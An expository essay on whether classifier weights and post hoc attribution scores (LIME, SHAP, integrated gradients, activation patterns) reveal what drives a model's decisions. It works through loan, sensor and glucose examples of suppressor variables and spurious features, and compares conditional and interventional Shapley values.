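# Whether a classifier's weights and explanations show what drives its decisions

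## What a classifier's weights and explanations are meant to tell us

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort X-rays into healthy and diseased, or loan applicants into those who will probably repay and those who probably won't. Most classifiers today learn their rule from past cases that have been labeled. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes the rule down, so anyone who wants to know why the model refused a loan has to work it out afterwards. If the model is simple enough, they read its numbers directly. Otherwise they run explanation software, which scores each part of the input for importance. Whether either method gives the right answer depends on what the person wanted to know, and "what drives this decision?"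 can mean at least three different things.

### A loan model with four features

Take an imaginary bank with records of past borrowers, each carrying a label: repaid or defaulted. The bank uses four features, a feature being one measured part of the input. They are the monthly income on the applicant's payslip, in thousands of dollars; the number of payments missed in the past two years; whether the applicant has a landline telephone; and whether the payslip comes from a month in which the employer paid a bonus. The bank fits a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Training gives each feature a weight (or coefficient), and the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

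score = −1.0 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.6 × landline − 0.4 × bonus month

One applicant has a payslip for 4,000 dollars from a bonus month, one missed payment and no landline. The score is −1.0 + 2.0 − 0.8 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.2. The model then converts the score into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which here comes to 0.45. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of exactly one half. The bank lends at one half or above, so it refuses. (A more cautious bank that wanted a 90% chance of repayment would put the threshold at a score of about 2.2 and leave the weights alone.)

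A weight is how much the score changes when one feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. If this applicant had a landline, the score would rise by 0.6, from -0.2 to 0.4, the probability would rise to 0.60, and the bank would lend.

Anyone can do this sum on paper, but a deep neural network may have millions of weights, most of which do not belong to any single feature. For such a network, the bank would need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. This is usually a set of attribution scores, numbers meant to show how important each feature was for one decision or for the model as a whole.

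### The common explanation methods

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature moves slightly from its current value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat it as a deep network's nearest counterpart to a linear model's coefficient. But they note that the gradient can be zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature brought the output to that level. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline (typically a black image for pictures) to the actual input.

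*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting some of the words in a text. It records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which reveals the features one at a time, measures how the expected output changes at each step, and averages those changes over every possible order. This averaging rule is the Shapley value from game theory. If the bank's features were independent and the average income were 5,000 dollars, SHAP would give the refused applicant's income a score of −0.5, because that income would be 1,000 dollars below average.

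Permutation importance concerns the whole model. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the error grows. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a version in which a value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the model's loss, and a value of 1 means that the loss doesn't change.

Image heat maps are mostly a way of displaying such scores: the software colours each pixel or patch by its attribution.

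All of these methods compare the input with a baseline that someone has to choose. An "absent" landline, for example, could mean a zero, the average over all applicants, or the value one would guess from the rest of the form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods that split a single prediction among the input's features and concludes that none is free of such assumptions.

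### Three meanings of "drives"

Saying that the landline "drove" the refusal could mean that the output depends on the landline entry, so that changing only that entry would change the score. This is a fact about the function alone, and the bank could check it without looking at any borrowers. It could also mean that landlines carry information about the label, so that knowing who has one helps predict who repaid. This was already true or false of the bank's customers before the bank trained any model. Or it could mean that landlines affect repayment, so that installing one would make an applicant more likely to repay.

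| Feature | Output depends on it | Carries information about repayment by itself | Affects repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | yes | yes |
| Landline | yes | yes | no |
| Landline, after the bank drops it from the model | no | yes | no |
| Payslip from a bonus month | yes | no | no |
| Automatic repayment from wages, which no past borrower had | no | no | yes |

Each of the last three rows fits only one of the three meanings. Dropping the landline from the model doesn't change who owns one. The bonus month is unrelated to who repays, but it inflates the income on the payslip, so the model subtracts 0.4 to correct for that. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Automatic repayment might prevent many defaults, but there is no record of it for a model to learn from.

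*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) draws these distinctions formally by defining what would make a feature irrelevant in each case. It also works out when the definitions coincide. If the bank handed out landlines by lottery, for example, any link between landlines and repayment would have to be an effect, because chance alone would have decided who got one. Dependence and information coincide only under stricter conditions, which loan records do not meet. The features must determine the outcome exactly, and no feature may be redundant.

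When we say a feature carries information about the label, we always need to specify whether it does so alone or given the other features. If the label is whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it. Conversely, in one of the simulated datasets that Raskutti and colleagues built, each feature that matters has a near copy, which predicts the outcome well by itself but adds nothing once the original is known.

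Shapley values can show either which features a model depends on or which features are informative, depending on how they are computed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used data on 25,535 people in a US health survey to train a linear model to predict death within five years, without body mass index as an input. One way of computing Shapley values changes each feature without regard to its correlations with the others, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The other way respects those correlations, and it gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the model and the second true to the data, and regard both as legitimate. An analyst who can compute both must still choose between them. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for cases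 where the analyst has the predictions but no access to the model, so only the data can be explained.

### Spurious features and confounders

Landlines presumably correlate with repayment because people with steady work and a settled home are more likely to have a landline and more likely to repay. A common cause like this, which produces a correlation between two things that do not affect each other, is called a confounder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that many machine learning papers apply the word to the misleading feature itself, and recommends keeping "confounder" for the common cause.

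The misleading feature is called a spurious feature, or shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold where people will use the model. The landline becomes spurious when the bank opens a branch in a city where hardly anyone under fifty has one, even those with steady work. The survey's running example is a classifier that uses the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. That correlation exists in nature, because waterbirds spend more time near water. Careless data collection can create others, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on the task. The background would be the right feature to use for sorting the pictures by habitat.

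*UNMASK* (2026) points out that a trained text classifier may rely on some of the spurious attributes in its data and ignore the rest. Finding a spurious correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that the model uses it, and the model's use of it has to be checked separately.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Classifiers are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass this check, because the shortcut also works on the held-out cases. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separate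 the classes, so accuracy on similar pictures cannot show which of the three the network uses. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can do worse than chance when that feature's correlation with the label reverses. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a classifier a shape that determines the label and a colour that agrees with the label 98% of the time in training. Training accuracy is close to 99%. On test data where the colour usually disagrees with the label, accuracy drops to 14%, while a model that uses only shape stays near 85% throughout. Anyone choosing between the two models on ordinary held-out accuracy would pick the one that fails when the correlation reverses. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional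 Regression* (2025) proves for linear regression that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training data.

People use explanations to look for flaws that can't be seen in a classifier's accuracy, and sometimes this works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation method LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But this kind of check depends on the explanation being accurate. If LIME had highlighted words about religion instead, the same classifier would have looked fine.

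### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg address that risk in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the bank's refusal letter lists a modest income and a missed payment but leaves out the landline, which would have reversed the decision. That letter is plausible. One that mentioned the landline would be more faithful, but most applicants would find it absurd. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) counts an explanation as plausible if it convinces people of the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

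Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, as when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would need no explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine software that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking displays and would do better at their task, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

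They hold simple models to the same standard, so someone still has to check the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". But they think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs.

### What people want explanations for

Faithfulness concerns only what the output depends on. People who ask for explanations often want more than that.

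Debugging starts with checking which features the model depends on, since a shortcut does harm only if the model uses it. But Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that explanations of the model function alone cannot show whether a feature is a confounded stand-in, a genuine cause or a suppressor. An auditor who saw the weight of −0.4 on the bonus month might reject the bank's model because it seems to judge people by their payslip dates, when the weight only corrects the income figure. To tell these cases apart, the auditor also needs to know how the data came about.

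To decide whether to rely on a single prediction, a person needs to know which features that prediction depended on, and needs outside knowledge of which features are informative. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The list shows the doctor what the prediction depended on, but the doctor needs medical knowledge to judge whether those symptoms are informative.

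A rejected applicant who wants to contest or reverse the decision needs to know what the model's output depends on. Chen and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then reset up to ten features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking that was true to the model. But a change that lowers the predicted risk may not lower the real risk, since an applicant who gets a loan by installing a landline is no more likely to repay it. As Haufe and colleagues observe, advice such as "increase your salary" usually assumes that the change will alter the real chance of default as well as the output, which is a claim about effects.

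Complaints of discrimination divide in a similar way. Removing sex from the application form ends the model's direct dependence on it, but approval rates may still differ between men and women because their incomes differ. Raskutti and colleagues show that the standard definitions of fairness differ in which kind of dependence they forbid: demographic parity forbids any statistical association between the protected attribute and the prediction, while counterfactual fairness forbids any causal effect of the attribute on the prediction.

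Scientists mostly use a model to learn about the world. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues found the opposite of their loan result. They took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model on it. The ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the cause. Another model might have kept a different gene. Fisher and colleagues stress that models of nearly equal accuracy can rely on quite different features. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, warns users that a high score is not by itself evidence of an effect. A high score does give a laboratory a reason to test one gene before another.

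## What the algebra of linear weights shows

The bank's loan model is linear, so its weights and constant are the whole model. Anyone who reads them has the exact rule, without relying on explanation software that could get it wrong. People still draw wrong conclusions from weights, but a few lines of algebra can show which conclusions are safe.

### Units and standardising

The bank records income in thousands of dollars and gives it a weight of 0.5. If it recorded income in dollars, training would produce a weight of 0.0005, and every applicant would get the same score and the same decision as before. (A training method that penalises large weights might give a slightly different model.) But income would then have the smallest weight of the four features. In units of ten thousand dollars, its weight would be 5, the largest. Features in different units therefore cannot be ranked by the size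 of their raw weights.

The usual remedy is to standardise the weights by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the feature's values spread. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the machine learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates this on a wage model built from a 1985 survey of 534 US workers. The largest raw weight, about −0.12, is for not being in a union. A year of experience has a weight of 0.035 and a year of age −0.031. But union membership is either 0 or 1, while the workers' ages range from 18 to 64. After standardising, experience, age and education have the largest weights.

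Standardised weights depend on the data as well as the model. If the bank opened a branch where incomes varied twice as much, income's standardised weight would double there, even though the model was the same.

Even after standardising, each weight assumes that the other features stay the same. Age has a negative weight in the wage model even though wages in the survey tend to rise with age. This is because the weight compares workers of different ages who have the same experience and schooling. According to scikit-learn, the weights of age and experience vary a good deal from sample to sample because the two features are so closely correlated, and a weight need not be a causal effect. For instance, education may partly stand in for aptitude, in which case its weight would overstate how much a subsidy for degrees could raise wages.

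### How an uninformative feature gets a weight

Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus a disturbance d, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d
x2 = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first gives x1 − x2 = s, so the weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly. The two weights are equal in size, even though the second sensor's reading contains none of the signal.

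Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) open *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* with this example. They were writing for neuroscientists, who often train a classifier to tell two mental states apart from brain recordings and then assume that the places with large weights are involved in those states. In their example, the signal is a brain response and the disturbance is a heartbeat. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

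The bonus month, the suppressor in the bank's model, works the same way. A bonus of 800 dollars adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the score through income, and the bonus month's weight of −0.4 cancels that increase.

The sign of a suppressor's weight can be as misleading as its size. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. What the patient ate is unrelated to whether they have diabetes. But the best classifier is a logistic regression with a weight of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrates, and someone who read the negative weight as a fact about the disease would conclude that a large breakfast protects against it. The weight is negative because breakfast accounts for part of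 the reading, so of two patients with the same glucose level, the one who ate less is more likely to have diabetes.

In most data, two features share only part of their noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyze such a classification problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature 1 is the label plus noise, and feature 2 is only noise. Both noises are normally distributed, with standard deviations s1 = 0.894 and s2 = 0.707 (variances 0.8 and 0.5). Let the correlation c between the two noises be 0.8.

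A classifier that uses only feature 1 predicts the class from that feature's sign, so it is wrong when noise shifts the value by more than 1 in the wrong direction. A shift of 1 is 1.12 standard deviations of the noise, so the classifier is right 86.8% of the time. A classifier that uses only feature 2 can do no better than chance.

A classifier with both features can use the second to estimate the noise in the first. The best estimate is feature 2 multiplied by c·s1/s2, which is 0.8 × 0.894 / 0.707 = 1.01. Subtracting it gives

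output = feature 1 − 1.01 × feature 2 = label + remaining noise

The remaining noise has a variance of s1²(1 − c²) = 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288 and a standard deviation of 0.537. It is independent of feature 2, so feature 2 cannot reduce it further and no other weights would give higher accuracy. An error now requires noise of 1.86 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 96.9%.

The weights are 1 and −1.01, so the feature with no information about the label has a weight slightly larger in magnitude. In a similar example, Haufe and colleagues chose numbers that gave the uninformative feature twice the weight of the informative one. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe and colleagues, says that such a feature's weight can be arbitrarily high.

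Those comparisons are less striking than they look because they depend on the units. When there are two features and one of them, the suppressor, is uncorrelated with the label, the suppressor's standardised weight divided by the other feature's equals the correlation between the features with its sign reversed. Here that ratio is −0.53, so the suppressor's standardised weight is about half the size of the other, and it can never be larger than the other in a problem of this kind. But no change of units can reduce the suppressor's weight to zero, so a reader who takes any clearly non-zero weight as a sign of information about the label will still be wrong.

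### Turning weights into patterns

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose is to convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. Weights describe how to combine the features to recover a signal. A pattern describes how strongly the recovered signal shows up in each feature. The conversion is

pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs) × weights × (inverse covariance of the output)

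For a classifier with a single output, this comes down to the covariance of each feature with the output, divided by the output's variance.

In the example, feature 1 has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, since the label itself has a variance of 1. Feature 2 has a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between the features is 0.8 × 0.894 × 0.707 = 0.506. The covariances with the output are then

feature 1: 1.8 − 1.012 × 0.506 = 1.288
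feature 2: 0.506 − 1.012 × 0.5 = 0

The output's variance is 1 + 0.288 = 1.288, so the pattern is (1, 0). Feature 2 gets zero because the subtraction removed exactly the part of the noise that varied with that feature.

To test this with more features, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 measurement channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal was present in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance in the upper left and upper right. They trained three versions of logistic regression and compared the weights and patterns with the true location of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights, depending on whether and how training penalised large weights, and 0.96 to 0.99 for the patterns. All the classifiers had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these were stable enough across the datasets to pass a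 significance test. The simulation was deliberately hard, with the signal making up only 10% of the data and the disturbance 60%.

They also checked the patterns and weights against physics, using real data. Scalp recordings of a resting person contain rhythms that come from small regions of the brain, and physics predicts how the activity of one such region spreads across the scalp. For five extracted rhythms, the best-fitting single source matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but matched the weights with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

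Brain researchers now use the conversion routinely. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a 400 × 400 grid of connections between brain regions, and uses a two-feature example of a suppressor to explain why it is needed. Weights are proportional to patterns only if the features are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in brain data. The same caution applies to linear probes, the small linear models that researchers train to read a property from a neural network's internal activity.

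A pattern can also mislead when the classifier is not the best possible one. Suppose the example classifier left out feature 2. The feature's weight would be zero, but its covariance with the output would be 0.506, because the output would still contain all the noise of feature 1. Dividing by the output's variance of 1.8 gives feature 2 a pattern value of 0.28, even though the classifier does not use it.

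| Classifier | Weight of feature 2 | Pattern value of feature 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both features | −1.01 | 0 | 97% |
| Uses only feature 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 87% |

In the second row, the pattern highlights a feature that the model ignores and that carries no information about the label. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise remaining in the output makes noisy channels show up in the pattern, so they advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

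In terms of the three meanings of "drives", a weight shows whether the output depends on a feature when the other features stay fixed. A pattern shows whether a feature varies with the output. If the output follows the label closely, the pattern is also good evidence of whether the feature alone carries information about the label. Neither the weight nor the pattern shows whether the feature affects the outcome.

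For some models, an analyst can compute the pattern from the training data without fitting the model. Least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a linear model to numbers, computes its weights by multiplying the covariances between features and label by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. Converting the weights to a pattern multiplies them by the matrix itself, which cancels the inverse and leaves the covariance of each feature with the label.

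Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend patterns to non-linear models. They fit a linear stand-in near one input and measure how the features of similar training cases vary with the stand-in's output. They want to explain the model and not only the data, so they use that output instead of the true label, which would explain the task. This ties the result to the model's behaviour, but it still shows only which features vary with the output, and a feature that the model needs for cancelling noise can still get a value of zero.

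### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn their objection to weights into a formal test. An explanation method has the statistical association property if it gives significantly non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. Weights fail this test in the example, since feature 2 has a weight of −1.01 but is independent of the label. The pattern of the best classifier passes, but the pattern of the classifier that ignores feature 2 fails, so any guarantee for patterns needs conditions. Several popular attribution methods also give importance to suppressors.

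The property requires a method to mark only associated features as important, but it does not require the method to find all of them. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it, so Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

"Associated" here means associated with the label alone, not given the other features, which is a disputable choice. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), no single importance score can measure both kinds of association. Feature 2 has no association with the label by itself but a strong one given feature 1, which is why accuracy rises by ten percentage points. The weight of −1.01 therefore reflects information about the label that feature 2 provides only in combination with feature 1.

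The choice matters most for features that are informative only together, like the earlier pair of coin tosses. A method that gives importance to either toss fails the test. Martin and Haufe accept that considering one feature at a time is not enough. (Their example multiplies two random features to get the label. It works if the features are −1 or 1, but with the printed values of 0 and 1, each feature would be informative alone.) They propose using knowledge of causes. In the diabetes example, someone who knows that breakfast and the disease both raise glucose can tell that the negative weight on carbohydrates is a correction. The data alone cannot show this, because a food that really protected against diabetes could also get a negative weight.

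### The dispute over weights

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that debugging, scientific discovery and the choice of interventions all depend on the assumption that an important feature is associated with the label. On this view, a method that highlights feature 2 is misleading, regardless of how the model uses that feature.

Others think an explanation should describe the model. Chen and colleagues accept both aims, but wrote that "being true to the model is the best choice for most applications". *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) quotes this and criticises it as a value judgment left implicit in the technical argument. If an explanation should be true to the model, the weight of −1.01 is correct, because the output falls by 1.01 when feature 2 rises by one and feature 1 stays the same.

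Suppose the features in the example come from two sensors and the second one breaks. If it always reads zero, accuracy falls from 97% to 87%. If it produces random noise with the usual variance but no connection to the first sensor, accuracy falls to 81%, which is worse than if the classifier had never used the second sensor. An engineer who looked only at the pattern and ignored the weight would see a zero for the second sensor and might not hurry to repair it.

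Accuracy does not fall if the shared disturbance disappears from both sensors at once, because there is nothing left to cancel. This is one way a suppressor differs from a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained on pictures with a watermark that carried no information about the class did equally well on pictures without it. An explanation that highlighted the watermark would not have been evidence of a shortcut, although an auditor could easily have mistaken it for such evidence.

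Haufe and colleagues' second example seems to favour their side more strongly. Let X2 be independent of the label Y, and let X1 = Y − X2. The best weights are 1 and 1, so X2 cancels out and the output is X1 + X2 = Y. They ask in what sense such a model "uses" X2, and state that intervening on X2 would not change the output.

That is true if the intervention happens in the world, because when X2 goes up by one, X1 goes down by one and their sum stays the same. But if someone edits only the entry for X2 before it reaches the model, the output rises by one. Haufe and colleagues contrast this with the noisy classification example, where they say an intervention could affect the output. Yet with the best weights, the output is statistically independent of the suppressor there too. In both examples, the effect on the output depends on whether the other feature changes with the suppressor.

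The same is true of the bank's refused applicant. The weight of −0.4 suggests that a payslip from an ordinary month would raise the score by 0.4, enough for a loan. But that payslip would also show 800 dollars less income, so the score would stay at −0.2. The score would rise only if a clerk changed the bonus entry and left the income alone. Chen and colleagues reset one feature at a time in their loan experiment, and *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* similarly argues that real applicants probably could not change such closely correlated features separately.

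A model can also give a non-zero weight to a protected attribute such as sex when that attribute is unrelated to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a non-zero weight. A clinician who saw that weight might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. If the clinic then removed sex from the model, healthy members of the sex with the higher normal level would start to get higher risk scores, and the scores would be more strongly associated with sex even though the model no longer used it as an input.

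So both sides are right about the quantity they care about. A weight correctly describes what the function does, and the error is to read it as describing the label. Haufe and colleagues go too far when they say that every common use of explanations needs the statistical association property. The engineer with the broken sensor does not need it, and neither does the developer in their own example, who wants to drop the features a model does not use and can identify them from its weights.

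The dispute also affects how researchers grade explanation methods. *Scrutinizing XAI* distinguishes features that influence a model from features associated with the label, and counts only the second group as correct answers. A method that faithfully reported the model's dependence on feature 2 would therefore score lower. Raskutti and colleagues argue that no definition of importance is universally correct, and that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if they target the same definition. By that rule, a low score on such a test shows that a method is unsuited to finding features associated with the label, not that it misdescribes the model.

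### Models that people can read directly

If explanation software can misreport a model, one solution is to do without the software. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough for people to read, such as short lists of rules or formulas with few features. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin holds that no separate explanation can be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the complex model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person reading it doesn't know which cases those are.

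An explanation can match a model's predictions and still list features the model does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may well depend on those rather than on race. The weight on race described ProPublica's model, and outsiders could not check whether COMPAS also used race because its formula was secret.

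Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, for data in tables with meaningful columns. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read the models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

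Haufe and colleagues reply that readable models have the same problem as explanation software. In both of their examples, only one linear model is best, and it gives the suppressor a non-zero weight, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by choosing another equally good linear model. A model with few features leaves fewer to investigate, but one of them may still be a suppressor. They add that advocates of readable models rarely state what a reader should conclude from them. With the same pair of weights, a model can be cancelling noise in one dataset and adding up two independent pieces of evidence in another. Wilming and colleagues go further in *Scrutinizing XAI*, saying that suppressors refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret.

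That conclusion is too strong, because Rudin uses "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not how the world works, and suppressors do not undermine explanations of that kind. Anyone with the two weights in the classification example can calculate every output exactly and predict how a broken sensor would change them. The weights do not show why feature 2 is there, though. To work that out, the reader needs to know something about the data, as the New York engineers did about their cables and the doctor does about breakfast. A readable model at least gives such a person the right weight to ask about, whereas outsiders discussing COMPAS were arguing over a weight that belonged to a different model.

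## What the mathematics of attribution scores shows

When a model is too large to read directly, people rely on attribution scores. Each scoring method has an exact definition, which determines which features get credit and what a reader can safely conclude. SHAP, for example, reveals the features one at a time, but its users disagree about what revealing a feature should mean.

### The Shapley formula

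Let v(S) be the output one would expect from knowing only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of a feature is the average, over every order in which the features could come, of

v(earlier features and this one) − v(earlier features only)

Two features can come in only two orders, so

score of x1 = ½ [v(x1) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(x1, x2) − v(x2)]
score of x2 = ½ [v(x2) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(x1, x2) − v(x1)]

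The two scores sum to v(x1, x2) − v(nothing), which is the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. Scores that sum to such a difference are called additive. (Many papers call this property completeness.)

Part of SHAP's appeal is a uniqueness proof from game theory. Only Shapley values divide the total so that features which always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature which never contributes gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. But the proof takes as given the function v, which assigns a value to each set of features, and there are two common ways to define v.

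### Conditional and interventional values

Suppose a model's output is x1, and it ignores a second feature, x2. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. In the case to be explained, both equal 1.

The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the scores must sum to 1. Anyone who knows x1 knows the output, so v(x1) and v(x1, x2) are both 1. The only value left to find is v(x2), the expected output for someone who knows only x2.

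The conditional version of SHAP averages over cases in which x2 really is 1. In those cases x1 averages 0.9, so v(x2) = 0.9:

x1: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.55
x2: ½ (0.9 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.45

The interventional version sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from all cases, ignoring the correlation. The average of x1 is then 0, so v(x2) = 0:

x1: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1
x2: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

The conditional scores, which Chen and colleagues call true to the data, measure how much each feature helps someone predict the model's output. The interventional scores, which they call true to the model, measure how much the output changes when someone changes a feature's entry in the input. Neither calculation uses the label, so even the conditional score of 0.45 shows only that x2 carries information about the output. If the model is inaccurate, x2 may carry little information about the label.

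### What each version costs

The credit that the conditional version gives to unused features depends on which of them the analyst includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the effect of adding an exact copy of a feature. By its formulas, adding a copy of x2 to the example lowers the score of x1 from 0.55 to 0.40, and x2 and its copy get 0.30 each. The model still uses only x1, but x2 and its copy now have more credit between them than x1 does. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures if only one included a redundant column.

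Conditional values are also hard to compute, because each subset of features needs its own conditional distribution. Chen and colleagues found a shortcut for linear models with normally distributed features, but the calculation for their gene data still took six hours on a laptop.

The interventional version avoids these problems but evaluates the model on inputs that rarely or never occur. In the example, it combines x2 = 1 with values of x1 below −1 about 16% of the time, although fewer than one in 100,000 real cases with x2 = 1 have such a low x1. This does no harm when the output is simply x1. But a complex model has had few or no training cases in that region, so its outputs there may be arbitrary, and they still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which the third feature is the product of the first two, so changing only one of the three almost always produces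 an impossible case.

People can deliberately exploit this to hide what drives a model's decisions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute such as race for realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones. Interventional SHAP assigned the sensitive attribute no importance.

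Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that intervenes on features but discards unrealistic inputs before averaging. It protects against this kind of manipulation, but it again gives some credit to unused features. If "realistic" means the central region containing 95% of the data, their formula gives x2 a score of about 0.33 in the example.

A method that uses only realistic inputs cannot always give all the credit to the features a model actually uses. Suppose x2 were an exact copy of x1. A model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 would then agree on every realistic input, so the method would have to give both models the same scores. It could not give all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second.

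### Who recommends which version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but computed it as if the features were independent, which amounts to the interventional version. According to Kumar and colleagues, several other widely used methods also compute interventional values. Many people who read SHAP scores are therefore looking at interventional values.

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argued for using marginal averages rather than conditional ones, and Taufiq and colleagues, who include two of the three, restate the argument. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the income entry that the model receives. Real incomes are tied to other facts about people, but anyone can change one entry on the form and leave the rest alone. To find the effect of setting an entry, one should therefore draw the other entries from their overall distribution. Conditional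 averages don't isolate this effect, because observing an income also changes what one should expect of the other features.

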